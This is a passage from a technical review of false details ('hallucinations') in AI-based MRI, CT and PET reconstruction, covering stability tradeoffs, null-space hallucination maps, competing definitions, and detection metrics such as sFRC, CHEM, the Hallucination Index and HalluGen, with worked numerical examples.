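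These results show that the networks are unstable, but they are weaker evidence that the attack can insert a chosen detail. Buğday and colleagues measured success mainly by the difference between the input and output scores, which shows that the images changed but not that the line appeared. They also treat the low values of the quantity that the search minimises, almost always $10^{-8}$ or less, as a sign of success. But that quantity includes a penalty for changes outside the target region, where they report large distortions, so the low values may reflect the small numerical scale of the images more than the accuracy of the attack. The researchers also marked the suspect structures themselves, without having radiologists read the images.

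They then tried to detect the altered scans by comparing each network's output with a classical reconstruction from the same data. Scores for altered and unaltered scans overlapped almost completely. They did not test whether the networks' outputs still matched the measurements. A white line probably affects some of the sampled frequencies, so that test might have caught part of the damage, though it could not have caught a false detail in the null space.

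### When a method is too stable

Iagaru and colleagues prove that making methods as stable as possible does not prevent false details either. Suppose a method returns a realistic image, and no permitted change in the noise moves that image by as much as half the diameter of the feasible set. By the earlier argument about consistent methods, some feasible object lies at least half the diameter away from the image. If that object is the patient, the method has transferred a false detail.

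The same theorem covers consistent methods that return several similar images, which matters for generative models that produce many images from one scan. Ten nearly identical outputs show that the model tends toward one answer, but not that the measurements support it.

For a method that gives one realistic answer, the argument holds without stability as long as the noise is the same as in this reading. Stability makes the error persist when the noise changes slightly. If the technician repeated the scan, a false detail from a stable method would probably reappear, while one from an unstable method might not.

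The two results therefore describe different ways of failing on the same detail, which the data do not determine. In the two-coil example, suppose the noise in the second reading can reach 0.5, so that patients at (7, 3) and (3, 7) can produce the same data. Suppose also that these are the only two realistic patients.

| Method | Result for the two patients |
|---|---|
| Solve exactly for both pixels | Correct without noise, but noise of 0.4 can turn either patient into the other |
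| Always return (7, 3) | Completely stable, but shows a false, realistic image for the patient at (3, 7) |
| Always return (5, 5) | Completely stable and off by 2.8 for both, but resembles neither patient |
| Return both (7, 3) and (3, 7) | Includes the correct image, but leaves the user to decide which it is |

Better data would remove the need to choose between accuracy and stability. If the noise in the second coil stayed below 0.2, one patient would always give a reading above 9.5 and the other a reading below it. Otherwise, the method has to return either a compromise such as (5, 5), which sacrifices accuracy and realism, or a spread of answers. The spread helps only if it covers the detail in question, and generative models can miss unlikely but feasible images, as the search methods discussed earlier showed.

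Training with added noise, also called jittering, does not remove the need to choose between accuracy and stability. The network receives many noisy versions of the same measurements and has to return the same image for all of them. This reduces amplification, but it adds no information about a detail that the scanner cannot resolve. The network moves away from the first row of the table towards the second or third. Iagaru and colleagues conclude that jittering does not protect against false details, although the resulting loss of accuracy may prevent some.

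*The troublesome kernel* describes an experiment in which researchers trained three networks on the same images, with about 17% of the spatial frequencies and with no noise, low noise or high noise. The networks trained with more noise were more stable but less accurate. Networks with proven stability exist for some problems, including certain MRI settings. *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* presents one such family, called FIRENETs, but concludes that a network's stability limits how well it can perform.

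### Whether worst cases matter in practice

A network that fails on a perturbation chosen to be as harmful as possible could still be reliable with ordinary noise from a hospital scanner, which isn't chosen that way. *The troublesome kernel* addresses this objection with a theorem about random noise. If every noise value is possible, as with a bell curve, the probability of a harmful one is greater than zero, but it could be as small as one in a trillion. The theorem also gives a probability close to 1 for certain bell-curve noise with a small non-zero average. In the proof, that average points in the harmful direction, and there is no particular reason to expect this of scanner noise.

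An evaluator can estimate the risk by comparing the perturbation with the scanner's noise. If the noise in each measurement is independent and has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the noise's component in any one direction also has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If a harmful perturbation has a total length of $\sigma$, noise reaches at least that far in the same direction about one time in six. If the length is $10\sigma$, this practically never happens.

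A perturbation can have a large total length even when every change is small. Altering each of 25,600 measurements by $0.1\sigma$ gives a length of $16\sigma$. This perturbation would be well below the noise in every measurement, but it would almost never arise by chance. Buğday and colleagues limited the change to each entry but did not compare it with the scanner's noise, so their attack does not show how often similar errors would occur in a clinic.

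*The troublesome kernel* gives one example in which random bell-curve noise with an average of zero made a network called DeepMRI-net remove an important feature from an image. The failure can therefore happen without a deliberate search for harmful noise, but one example does not show how often it happens. Patient movement may also cause it, since movement can change the data in a more organised way than random noise. Morshuis and others tested small rotations for this reason in 2022.

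Researchers also disagree about whether neural networks are less stable than the methods they replace. In 2021, Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel tested the U-Net, the E2E-VarNet and classical methods with perturbations tailored to each, and found all of them vulnerable. In 2022, Genzel, Macdonald and März found that trained networks were about as robust as total-variation minimisation, a classical method that penalises brightness differences between neighbouring pixels. Buğday and colleagues write that the literature tends to favour classical methods on stability, but that there is no consensus.

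Differences in training may explain part of the disagreement. The experiment with three noise levels, which was based on the work of Genzel and his co-authors, shows that the same type of network can be fragile or robust depending on its training. The scanner also matters, because at high acceleration even several coils measure some details only faintly, and any method that recovers those details must be sensitive to noise. A fair test would apply perturbations of the same size to a network and a classical method, and compare their accuracy and stability.

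Classical methods have one theoretical advantage, a bound on their error. If the true image is close to sparse and the sampling pattern meets certain conditions, the error of a sparsity method is at most a constant times the image's departure from sparsity, plus another constant times the noise. Under these conditions, two very different sparse images cannot have nearly the same measurements, so the tradeoff theorem does not apply. The guarantee is weaker for a patient whose image is not close to sparse. *The troublesome kernel* argues that the resulting errors usually look like processing artefacts, which a radiologist is more likely to recognise than invented anatomy.

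### Realism and fidelity

Even without noise, making reconstructions look more realistic can make them less accurate. Blau and Michaeli showed in 2018 that perceptual quality (how closely outputs resemble real images) trades off against distortion (how far they are from the true image). Cohen and colleagues built on this result in 2024 with a related tradeoff between perceptual quality and uncertainty. Iagaru and colleagues take the 2024 work to suggest that pursuing high perceptual quality increases the risk of false details.

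Suppose that 90% of the single-coil scanner's patients with a reading of 10 have the image (8, 2) and the other 10% have (2, 8). The average of these images, (7.4, 2.6), gives the lowest possible mean squared error, 6.48, but it matches no patient's image. Always returning (8, 2) gives a realistic image and raises the error only slightly, to 7.2. However, it shows the wrong side as brighter for every patient in the rarer group.

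A generative method might instead draw an image at random, choosing (8, 2) nine times out of ten. Together, its outputs would match the patient population, but the image would be wrong for 18% of patients, and the mean squared error would be 12.96, twice the minimum. The error doubles in this way whenever a method draws one image at random from the correct posterior. Showing several draws could reveal the ambiguity, but in this example, three draws would all be (8, 2) about 73% of the time.

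## Separating errors caused by the prior from other errors

A reconstruction can be wrong because noise altered the measurements, because the forward model does not match what the scanner did, or because the prior filled a gap in the data incorrectly. A longer scan reduces noise, and calibration improves the forward model, but a poor prior requires different training data or another reconstruction method. Subtracting the true image from the reconstruction gives an error map that combines errors from all three causes.

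In 2021, Bhadra and colleagues proposed a way to isolate errors that come from the prior. They reserve the word "hallucination" for these errors and use hallucination maps to show where the errors occur in the image. The maps work for any reconstruction method, as long as the forward model is linear.

### How to compute a hallucination map

The calculation starts from a baseline image computed without expectations about anatomy. The pseudoinverse of the forward model, $A^+$, produces this image by fitting the data and setting the image's null-space component to zero. For the two-pixel scanner that measures only a sum, it divides the reading equally between the pixels, so 10 becomes (5, 5). In single-coil MRI, it fills the missing k-space lines with zeros and applies the inverse Fourier transform.

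The singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks the forward model into independent image patterns and shows how strongly the scanner measures each one. Recovering a pattern means dividing its measured value by that strength, which amplifies the noise in weakly measured patterns. The truncated pseudoinverse, $A_P^+$, therefore uses only the $P$ strongest patterns and assigns the rest to the generalized null space.

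The two-coil version of the toy scanner measures two patterns, with strengths of about 1.95 and 0.05. The strong pattern is close to the sum of the pixels, and the weak one is close to their difference. Recovering the weak pattern multiplies noise by about 20, so an evaluator who accepts at most tenfold amplification would drop it.

Given a reconstruction $\hat{x}$, the true image $x$ and the measurements $y$, the steps are as follows:

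1. Compute the baseline image, $x_{tp} = A_P^+ y$.
2. Simulate a scan of the reconstruction and apply the truncated pseudoinverse to the result. This gives the reconstruction's measurement component, $\hat{x}_{meas} = A_P^+ A\hat{x}$.
3. Subtract the measurement component from the reconstruction to get its null component, $\hat{x}_{null}$. Find the true image's null component, $x_{null}$, in the same way.
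4. Compute the measurement map, $\hat{x}_{meas} - x_{tp}$.
5. Compute the null map, $\hat{x}_{null} - x_{null}$, and set it to zero at any pixel where $\hat{x}_{null}$ is zero.
6. Process the null map to keep only the features that matter for a particular task, such as finding lesions. The result is the task-specific map.

Suppose the true image is (8, 2), the reading is 10 without noise, and the network returns (2, 8).

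| | True image | Reconstruction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement component | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | (0, 0) |
| Null component | (3, −3) | (−3, 3) | (−6, 6) |
| Whole image | (8, 2) | (2, 8) | (−6, 6) |

The reconstruction agrees with the baseline on everything the scanner measured, so the measurement map is zero and the whole error lies in the null map. There was no noise and the forward model was correct, so the prior must have put the brighter pixel on the wrong side.

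With noise, the total error has three parts:

$$\hat{x} - x = (\hat{x}_{null} - x_{null}) + (\hat{x}_{meas} - x_{tp}) + (x_{tp} - x_{meas})$$

The last part is the baseline's error, which comes from noise and mistakes in the forward model. If noise raises the reading to 11 and the network returns (4, 8), the total error is (−4, 6). The null component accounts for (−5, 5) of this, the network's departure from the data for (0.5, 0.5), and the noise in the baseline for another (0.5, 0.5).

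The measurement map needs no true image, so an evaluator can compute it for any patient. But it can show an error in a good reconstruction. If the reading is 11 and the network correctly returns (8, 2), the map is (−0.5, −0.5), because the network removed noise that is still in the baseline. Bhadra and colleagues acknowledge that differences in how methods handle noise can affect this map. The null map is the important one for methods with a data-consistency step, because that step corrects errors in the measurement component.

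### A test on adult and paediatric brains

Bhadra and colleagues tried the maps on simulated single-coil MRI with threefold undersampling. They trained a U-Net on 2,500 adult brain images from fastMRI and validated it on another 500. They tested it on 69 other adult images and 69 images from a paediatric epilepsy surgery dataset, which came from different scanners.

The U-Net was compared with total-variation minimisation and deep image prior, two methods that need no training images. Deep image prior fits an untrained network to a single patient's measurements and relies on the network's architecture to favour natural-looking images.

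The test measurements contained ordinary random noise and phase noise, which shifts each measured wave within its cycle. None of the reconstruction methods accounted for these shifts, so the phase noise acted as an error in the forward model.

In one adult image, all three methods showed the same false structure. It appeared in a processed version of the error map but not in the corresponding hallucination map. The researchers attributed it to phase noise and did not count it as a hallucination. The agreement between the methods also suggests that the priors did not cause it, since three different priors are unlikely to produce the same false structure in the same place.

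Averaging many reconstructions separates the causes less well. The researchers reconstructed 100 versions of a scan with the same phase noise and new random noise each time, then subtracted the true image from the average. The random noise mostly cancelled out, but artefacts from the phase noise remained alongside errors from the prior.

On a paediatric image, the U-Net drew distinct false structures that the other two methods did not, and the null map highlighted them. To find such structures automatically, the researchers made a task-specific map. They removed the background, evened out the map's intensities and blurred it, kept the top 5% of values, and deleted regions smaller than 100 pixels. Within the remaining regions, they measured how similar each reconstruction was to the true image. The median SSIM scores were:

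| Method | Adult images | Paediatric images |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Total variation | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Deep image prior | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The U-Net's clear lead on adults disappeared on the paediatric images. This fits the idea that a learned prior helps most with patients who resemble the training set. But the paediatric images differed in patient age, surgical history and scanner, so the study cannot show which difference mattered. Each method was also scored on different parts of the image, because each had its own map.

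The 5% rule flags the worst part of every task-specific map, however small the errors, so even a nearly perfect reconstruction can have flagged regions. The map helps a person decide where to look, but the size of the flagged area does not measure how much a method hallucinates.

### Costs and weak points

Computing the null map requires the true object, so it can be used in tests with a reference scan but not for new patients. Iagaru and colleagues give this as a reason for developing methods that do not need a reference scan.

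The decomposition also requires the system matrix, which is the forward model written as a table of numbers. Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, note that developers may not have access to this matrix or to the scanner details needed to build it. Even with the matrix, computing the SVD can take more memory than is available. Single-coil MRI avoids this problem because the Fourier transform can be used instead of the SVD.

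For computed tomography (CT), *DM4CT* (Shi, Pelt and Batenburg, 2026) uses an iterative calculation instead. Software simulates a scan of the image, converts the result back into image form, subtracts a fraction of it from the image and repeats until the simulated measurements are almost zero. The remaining image is the null component. For the two-pixel image (2, 8), subtracting a quarter of the sum from each pixel gives (−0.5, 5.5), then (−1.75, 4.25), and eventually (−3, 3).

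Shi and colleagues used this to compare diffusion methods on simulated CT scans with 40 viewing angles and no noise. A method that only nudged the image towards the measurements had a larger null component than one that enforced a close fit to them. They did not subtract the true null component, so the comparison measures how much the prior contributed but not whether that contribution was right. For example, the correct image (8, 2) and the wrong image (2, 8) have null components of the same size.

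Evaluators must also choose two thresholds. The first sets how faint a pattern must be to belong to the generalized null space. If the two-coil scanner has no noise and returns (2, 8) for a patient at (8, 2), an amplification limit of 10 puts nearly all of the error in the null map. A limit of 30 leaves nothing in the null space, so the same error moves to the measurement map. The second threshold sets how large a value in the finished map must be to count. According to Kc and colleagues, no universal rule exists for choosing it, and a setting that works for one reconstruction problem may work badly for another.

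Bhadra and colleagues blank out part of the null map so that the baseline image, which uses no prior, never counts as hallucinated. This rule can give nearly identical images very different null maps. For a patient at (8, 2), the baseline (5, 5) has an empty null map, even though it misses the difference between the pixels, while (5.01, 4.99) has a null map of (−2.99, 2.99). The researchers note that an image with an empty map can still contain artefacts.

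A more serious problem is that noise can cause errors in the null component, although Bhadra and colleagues attribute these errors to the prior alone. A learned method usually infers the null component from the measured component, so if its estimate of the measured component is wrong, the null component will probably be wrong too. *Separating Intrinsic Ambiguity from Estimation Uncertainty in Deep Generative Models* (2026) makes this dependence explicit with a model that first estimates the measured component and then draws a null component to go with it.

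Suppose every patient's left pixel is four times as bright as the right, and the network has learned this. Noise raises the reading for a patient whose true values are (8, 2) from 10 to 12, so the network returns (9.6, 2.4). The error in the null component is (0.6, −0.6), although the prior was right for this patient. Phase noise could have entered the null maps in the brain study in the same way. An evaluator with simulated data can check for this by repeating the reconstruction without noise and with the correct forward model. Any null error that disappears did not come from the prior alone.

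### What counts as a hallucination

The phase-noise structure in the image was false, but it was not a hallucination under this definition. Other researchers define hallucinations by their appearance rather than their cause.

In *DREAM*, a position statement on nuclear medicine imaging, Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2025) count as hallucinations AI-generated abnormalities or artefacts that look realistic but are false when compared with a reference scan. They exclude missed lesions and uniform shifts in brightness, which they call general errors or biases. They argue that hallucinations in their field typically appear as small added abnormalities, but one of their examples is a scan with "false negative perfusion", which seems to be an omission. Kc and colleagues count both false additions and the removal of true structures as hallucinations.

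*Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) divides hallucinations into two types. Type I is a visible artefact that a viewer can often recognise from the reconstruction alone. Type II is a plausible detail that conflicts with the true image. Both types consist of content that looks meaningful and that the reconstruction method introduced or substantially amplified, so blurring and missing texture do not necessarily count.

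They also tested the role of the prior. Their diffusion method alternates between a step based on the prior and a correction based on the measurements. They made the prior step more cautious and left the correction rule unchanged. On photographs of faces with a square missing, people who could see the original judged the modified method's images more faithful in 91.1% of the comparisons that were not ties. This is good evidence that the prior step contributes to false detail, but it does not show what caused any single error.

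*Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration, 2025) defines hallucinations as plausible errors, which may be harmful or benign. Streaks across a CT image are ordinary artefacts because a radiologist can recognise them as errors, while two loops of bowel where the patient has one are a hallucination. Whether an error is plausible enough to count depends on the task and on who is looking, so the same error could fool a trainee but not a specialist.

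The table applies these definitions to five errors, using the most likely reading of any that are unclear. The errors from the network and from total variation are assumed to lie in the null space.

| Error | Bhadra and colleagues | Xia and colleagues | Jin and colleagues | Granstedt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A network adds a realistic lesion | Yes | Yes | Yes, Type II | Yes |
| Phase noise puts a realistic false structure in a network's image | No | Yes | No, unless the network amplifies it | Yes |
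| A network replaces a lesion with normal tissue | Yes | No | Yes, Type II | Yes |
| Total variation smooths away fine structure | Yes | No | No | Usually not |
| A network draws an obviously impossible shape | Yes | No | Yes, Type I | No |

If each error occurred once in a test, the number of hallucinations under the four definitions would be four, two, three and three, respectively. The last two totals are equal but don't include the same three errors.

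Maps based on different definitions also disagree on real images. Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025), in *CHEM*, compared the null map with their own map, which flags local patterns whose error exceeds a margin set on other images. Both maps require the true image. On one sharpened galaxy image, the null map covered the equivalent of 46% of the picture, while versions of their map covered about 1.5% to 3%. When they took the top 1% of pixels from each map, only 3% to 5% of the pixels selected by either map were in both, compared with about 0.5% expected by chance. There is no agreed set of true hallucinations to show which map is better.

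The right definition depends on the decision. A developer choosing between retraining a network and recalibrating a scanner needs to know what caused an error. A hospital deciding whether to use the images needs to know how often they show false structures or miss real ones, whatever the cause.

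## Comparing a reconstruction with a full scan

Software can score a reconstruction against a fully sampled scan of the same patient without a radiologist. Researchers usually get both images from one full scan by deleting some of its data and reconstructing from the rest, as they do for training. They commonly report one number for the whole image, such as the mean squared error or SSIM. These numbers can track overall blur and noise, but a small lesion covers so few pixels that adding or erasing it hardly affects them.

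### Why whole-image scores miss lesions

Take an image of 320 by 320 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1. It contains a lesion of 8 by 8 pixels that is 0.2 brighter than its surroundings. Method A keeps the lesion but gets every pixel wrong by 0.02, at random up or down. Method B gets every pixel wrong by only 0.018 but also replaces the lesion with normal tissue. Their mean squared errors are

$$\text{A: } 0.02^2 = 0.000400$$

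$$\text{B: } 0.018^2 + \frac{64}{102{,}400} \times 0.2^2 = 0.000349$$

Method B scores better, although it erased the lesion. B also has a higher peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), at 34.6 decibels to 34.0. PSNR expresses the same error on a logarithmic scale, where higher is better.

SSIM compares brightness, contrast and pattern in a small window, moves the window across the image and averages the results. A window of 7 by 7 pixels has 98,596 possible positions in this image, and only 196 of them touch the lesion. Even if the score fell from 1 to 0 in all 196, the average would fall only to 0.998.

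Scoring just the area around the lesion would solve the problem if the evaluator knew where to look, but a false lesion can appear anywhere. Sharpness can also distort the scores. In *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) give examples from brain scans and industrial photographs where images with false structures score better on PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS (a score based on features extracted by a neural network) than slightly blurred but correct ones. People may have a similar difficulty. In *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues (2026) warn that AI can widen the gap between how good an image looks and how much information it holds.

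### How sFRC works

Kc and colleagues, at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), developed scanning Fourier ring correlation (sFRC) to find false structures one small patch at a time. The FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* now includes it. The software takes the same patch from the reconstruction and the reference, computes the Fourier transform of each, and groups the spatial frequencies into rings, from coarse detail to fine. For each ring $q_i$ it calculates

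$$\mathrm{FRC}(q_i) = \frac{\sum_{q \in q_i} \hat f_1(q)\, \hat f_2^*(q)}{\sqrt{\sum_{q \in q_i} |\hat f_1(q)|^2 \; \sum_{q \in q_i} |\hat f_2(q)|^2}}$$

Here $\hat f_1$ and $\hat f_2$ are the two transforms, and the star marks the complex conjugate. The result is 1 if the patterns in the ring match and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose a ring has two components, with values (3, 4) in the reference. A reconstruction with (4, 3) gets 24/25, or 0.96, and one with (4, −3) gets 0. A reconstruction with (6, 8) gets 1 because the formula ignores overall strength, so it would not detect a uniform loss of contrast across a patch.

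The correlation usually falls as the detail gets finer, partly because noise dominates the finest detail. sFRC finds the frequency at which the correlation drops below a fixed level, 0.5 for CT and 0.75 for MRI in these tests. If that frequency is too low, the software draws a red box around the patch. The evaluator sets the cut-off, called the hallucination threshold, as follows:

1. Mark hallucinated patches in a few images, using experts or a hallucination map.
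2. Find the frequency at which the correlation drops below the fixed level in each marked patch.
3. Set the threshold just above the highest of these frequencies.
4. Apply the same threshold to all the other images.

Step 3 ensures that sFRC flags every marked example, but it does not limit false alarms. In the CT test, patches of 32 by 32 pixels or less raised more false alarms, while patches of 96 by 96 or more diluted small errors with correct tissue, so the researchers chose 64 by 64.

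### What sFRC found in CT and MRI

The main CT test was super-resolution, in which a network restores images that software has shrunk by a factor of four. Kc and colleagues trained two networks, SRGAN and SR-WGAN, on smooth images from six patients and tested them on 188 slices from a seventh, in a smooth version like the training data and a sharper version made from the same scan. They tuned the threshold on false plaques, indentations and distortions they had marked in five slices after consulting a medical officer. These slices came from the test patient, so the results don't show how well the threshold works for other patients.

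| Method | SSIM, smooth | Patches flagged, smooth | SSIM, sharp | Patches flagged, sharp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRGAN | 0.945 | 3.7% | 0.860 | 6.5% |
| SR-WGAN | 0.970 | 4.2% | 0.878 | 7.5% |
| Bicubic interpolation | 0.904 | 36.8% | 0.818 | 39.0% |

Some of the flagged patches contained kinds of error that nobody had marked during tuning. In one, SRGAN had made fat look like air. This could mislead a radiologist, because even a little air in the wrong place can be a warning sign.

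Both networks had a higher rate of flagged patches on the sharp images, which differed from their training data. But the rate also rose by 2.2 percentage points for bicubic interpolation, which fills in pixels by a fixed formula and has no training data. SRGAN's rate rose only slightly more, by 2.8 points. Sharp images are probably harder for any method, so the unfamiliar data may explain only part of the increase.

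The name "hallucination rate" also fits bicubic interpolation poorly. Bicubic interpolation blends neighbouring pixels and can hardly invent anatomy, yet sFRC flagged about ten times as many of its patches as SRGAN's. This is consistent with Kc and colleagues' definition, which counts over-smoothing as a hallucination, but it means the rate measures missing detail as well as false detail. An evaluator who cares about invented lesions has to inspect the flagged patches to tell the two apart.

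SR-WGAN had better SSIM and PSNR than SRGAN but more flagged patches. Kc and colleagues say the higher number of flagged patches could mean more hallucinations or more false alarms, and they identify one apparent false alarm in SR-WGAN's output.

For MRI, they reused the adult-trained U-Net and five of the paediatric brain images from the study by Bhadra and colleagues. They tuned sFRC on the hallucination map of one image and tested it on the other four, which gave 196 patches.

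| Data used | Method | SSIM | Patches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all | Inverse Fourier transform | 0.96 | 1.0% |
| Half | Inverse Fourier transform | 0.95 | 11.2% |
| A third | Inverse Fourier transform | 0.92 | 30.6% |
| A third | U-Net | 0.93 | 21.9% |
| A third | Total variation | 0.93 | 21.4% |

The U-Net and total variation repaired some of the damage from undersampling, but still had about twice as many flagged patches as a plain reconstruction from half the data. The two methods' rates are not strictly comparable with each other, because total variation had a slightly stricter threshold.

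SSIM ranks these five results in the same order as sFRC, except for a tie between the U-Net and total variation. But the U-Net's SSIM is only 0.03 below that of the nearly complete scan, even though the U-Net has 43 flagged patches and the nearly complete scan has 2. This test therefore shows that SSIM can make serious local errors look minor.

The third test used PAIL, a method that combines neural networks with a model of CT physics, on a scan with only 36 viewing angles. With a threshold of 0.33 cycles per millimetre and 64-pixel patches, sFRC flagged nothing. With a threshold of 0.5 and 48-pixel patches, it flagged several regions, in which a medical officer confirmed false dark bands, a smoothed bowel wall and other errors. The number of hallucinations sFRC detects in an image therefore depends on the settings. Kc and colleagues propose plotting the hallucination rate over a range of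 thresholds, similar to the curve of hits against false alarms used for diagnostic tests, but they have not yet validated this approach.

### False alarms and missed errors

A medical officer helped review the flagged MRI patches and found real anomalies in the great majority. This suggests few false alarms in the four images, but nobody marked all the errors in advance, so the study cannot measure what share sFRC caught. On one MRI image, both sFRC and the hallucination map missed distorted folds and thickened grey matter. Only sFRC missed damage to the fornix, a bundle of nerve fibres, in a total-variation image, and only the map missed a fold that the U-Net had removed. The two methods overlapped on most other regions, but the researchers had tuned sFRC to match the map, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

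sFRC missed some errors on one CT slice but marked them with boxes three or five slices further on. Kc and colleagues therefore recommend running it on a whole stack. This helps catch a false structure that extends through several slices, but sFRC could still miss one confined to a single slice.

Ordinary artefacts cause more false alarms. When the researchers simulated CT images with blur, heavy noise, geometric distortion or missing angles, sFRC flagged most patches in every image. They advise using whole-image scores for such visible errors, and they expect sFRC to need retuning for methods that remove noise.

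### The Hallucination Index

Another approach compares many reconstructions at once. Tivnan, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Index*, begin with what a hallucination is not. Adding noise to the true image makes it worse, but no machine learning is involved, so by their definition the result contains no hallucination. Their reference is therefore the true image with enough noise added to match the reconstructions. The index is the Hellinger distance between the distribution of reconstructions, $p$, and the distribution of reference images, $q$:

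$$H(p, q) = \sqrt{1 - \int \sqrt{p(\hat x)\, q(\hat x)}\; d\hat x}$$

The index is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. To estimate it, the researchers simulated 64 noisy measurements of each object, reconstructed all of them, and treated both distributions as bell curves. Unlike a null-space map, the index also covers errors in what the scanner measured. A network that only removes noise can invent structure even when there is no null space.

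They tested the index on 1,000 electron-microscope images of brain tissue, using a diffusion model. Better measurements lowered both the squared error and the index. Running more denoising steps lowered the squared error but raised the index, so they concluded that more aggressive denoising causes more hallucination.

Part of that trade-off comes from the formula. For one pixel, if both distributions have noise $\sigma$ and their averages differ by $e$, the index is

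$$H = \sqrt{1 - \exp\left(-\frac{e^2}{8\sigma^2}\right)}$$

An error of 0.02 gives an index of 0.07 when the noise is 0.1, 0.63 when the noise is 0.01, and nearly 1 when it is 0.001. Denoising therefore raises the index unless it also reduces the error enough. The researchers acknowledge that the index is always 100% for methods that produce noise-free images. They defend this as accurate because none of the remaining variation is noise, but it means the index cannot rank such methods.

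Kc and colleagues computed Hellinger distances for their MRI images and got a worse result for the nearly complete scan (0.264) than for the U-Net (0.230). The index requires matched noise levels, so noise in the full scan may explain this result if they did not match the levels first.

Xia and colleagues tried the index on denoised PET scans. The model that produced clearer images also had a higher index and more false content. They suggest calculating the index over small patches, since a single value for the whole body hides local differences. They also note that nobody knows what value would be unacceptable, that a Gaussian noise model fits PET poorly, and that the index gives a false spot in the liver no more weight than one in a less critical organ.

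### CHEM

The conformal hallucination estimation metric (CHEM), by Li and colleagues, looks for errors that are unusually large for the method under test. It first breaks the image into wavelets or shearlets, which are small patterns of different sizes and positions. Using calibration images with known truth, it then sets a margin $R_j$ for each pattern $j$, wide enough to contain the method's error about 99% of the time. On new test images, only the excess counts, up to a cap $\theta$:

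$$H_j = \min\{\max(|\text{error}_j| - R_j,\, 0),\ \theta\}$$

If the margin is 0.05, errors of 0.02 and 0.04 add nothing, and an error of 0.30 adds 0.25. Small errors spread over the whole image therefore cannot obscure a large local error, as they can in the mean squared error.

The drawback of CHEM is that each method gets its own margins, so a network that was always wrong by 0.30 would have a margin of about 0.30 and a score near zero. As long as the test images resemble the calibration images, about 1% of errors exceed the margin for every method, and CHEM mainly measures how bad those errors are. It needs to be read alongside an ordinary error score.

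Li and colleagues found that, on galaxy images, a small network called Learnlets had about the same squared error as a U-Net but a much better CHEM score. As training continued, the U-Net's training loss kept falling while its CHEM score got worse. They also tested photographs, but not medical images, so it is unclear whether the margins would work on anatomy.

### Testing the metrics with synthetic hallucinations

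Labelling real hallucinations by hand is unreliable. When two experts marked hallucinated patches in 50 images for Kim and colleagues, their agreement was 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. An evaluator can get around this problem by adding false structures on purpose. A published peer review of the paper by Tivnan and colleagues asked for this check, with structures of various sizes and shapes.

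HalluGen, the method Kim and colleagues developed, makes the hallucinations instead. It uses a diffusion model trained on healthy brain scans, which normally builds a realistic image while steering it towards the measurements. HalluGen changes the steering inside one to three small patches, in one of two ways:

- For an "intrinsic" hallucination, it pushes the patch away from the measurements, so the result contradicts the data.
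- For an "extrinsic" hallucination, it pushes the patch away from the true image but keeps it consistent with the measurements, like an image of (3, 7) for a patient at (7, 3).

The push stops for the last few steps so the model can smooth the result into realistic anatomy. A final check rejects images that don't fit the intended type. The researchers made one hallucination of each type for each of 1,450 simulated low-field MRI slices and kept an unaltered reconstruction of each slice for comparison. Two experts who tried to tell altered images from unaltered ones were right 50.5% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

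With HalluGen, evaluators can choose the type and location of a hallucination, but not its exact shape. Severity depends mostly on the number and size of the patches. Making the push 20 times stronger raised the squared error by only about 7%. HalluGen also works less well in smooth regions, where the diffusion model tends to restore normal tissue.

The researchers then tested existing metrics on these images and on 300 real outputs from three other networks, which they had labelled by hand. The table gives each metric's area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it scores a random hallucinated image as worse than a random clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

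| Metric | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Real outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| SSIM | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Multi-scale SSIM | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| LPIPS | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| SHAFE with ResNet50 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| SHAFE with DINOv3 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS performed close to chance on most of these tests. Even at its best cut-off, SSIM missed 99% of the hallucinated images. Multi-scale SSIM, which repeats the comparison at several resolutions, did well on intrinsic hallucinations but scored the extrinsic ones higher than the clean images 79% of the time, possibly because the extrinsic patches fitted the measurements better than the unaltered reconstructions did. Those reconstructions also came from a generative model, so some of the "clean" images may contain hallucinations.

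SHAFE is the researchers' own metric. It blurs both images slightly, extracts features from each patch with a neural network such as ResNet50 or DINOv3, and gives the most weight to the patches that differ most. If 99 patches differ from the reference by 0.01 and one differs by 0.20, the plain average is 0.012, barely more than the 0.010 for an image without the bad patch. SHAFE's weighting produces a score of almost exactly 0.20.

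The real outputs are the fairer test of SHAFE because the researchers chose some of its settings using HalluGen images. On these outputs, the DINOv3 version was clearly ahead, but the ResNet50 version only matched PSNR. The benchmark did not include sFRC, CHEM or the Hallucination Index, so it does not show whether any of them would do better.

### When there is no reference scan

Like the null map, all of these metrics need a reference scan, so an evaluator cannot use them to check a new patient's image.

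Xia and colleagues describe two possible substitutes. The first compares the network's internal features for a new image with a bank of features from reliable images, and treats a large distance as a warning. The bank is specific to one network, so these distances cannot be used to rank different networks. The second estimates the precision of several methods from their measurements alone, but it assumes a linear relationship between measured and true values, which may not hold for generative models.

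Kim and colleagues used HalluGen images to train a detector that receives only the reconstruction and the measurements. Its AUC was 0.91 for intrinsic hallucinations, 0.77 for extrinsic ones and 0.73 for real outputs. Extrinsic hallucinations agree with the measurements, so the detector has to rely on what it learned about normal brains or on traces left by the generator to catch them. The training images showed only healthy adults, so the detector could mistake a real but unfamiliar lesion for a hallucination.

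## Testing reconstructions with radiologists

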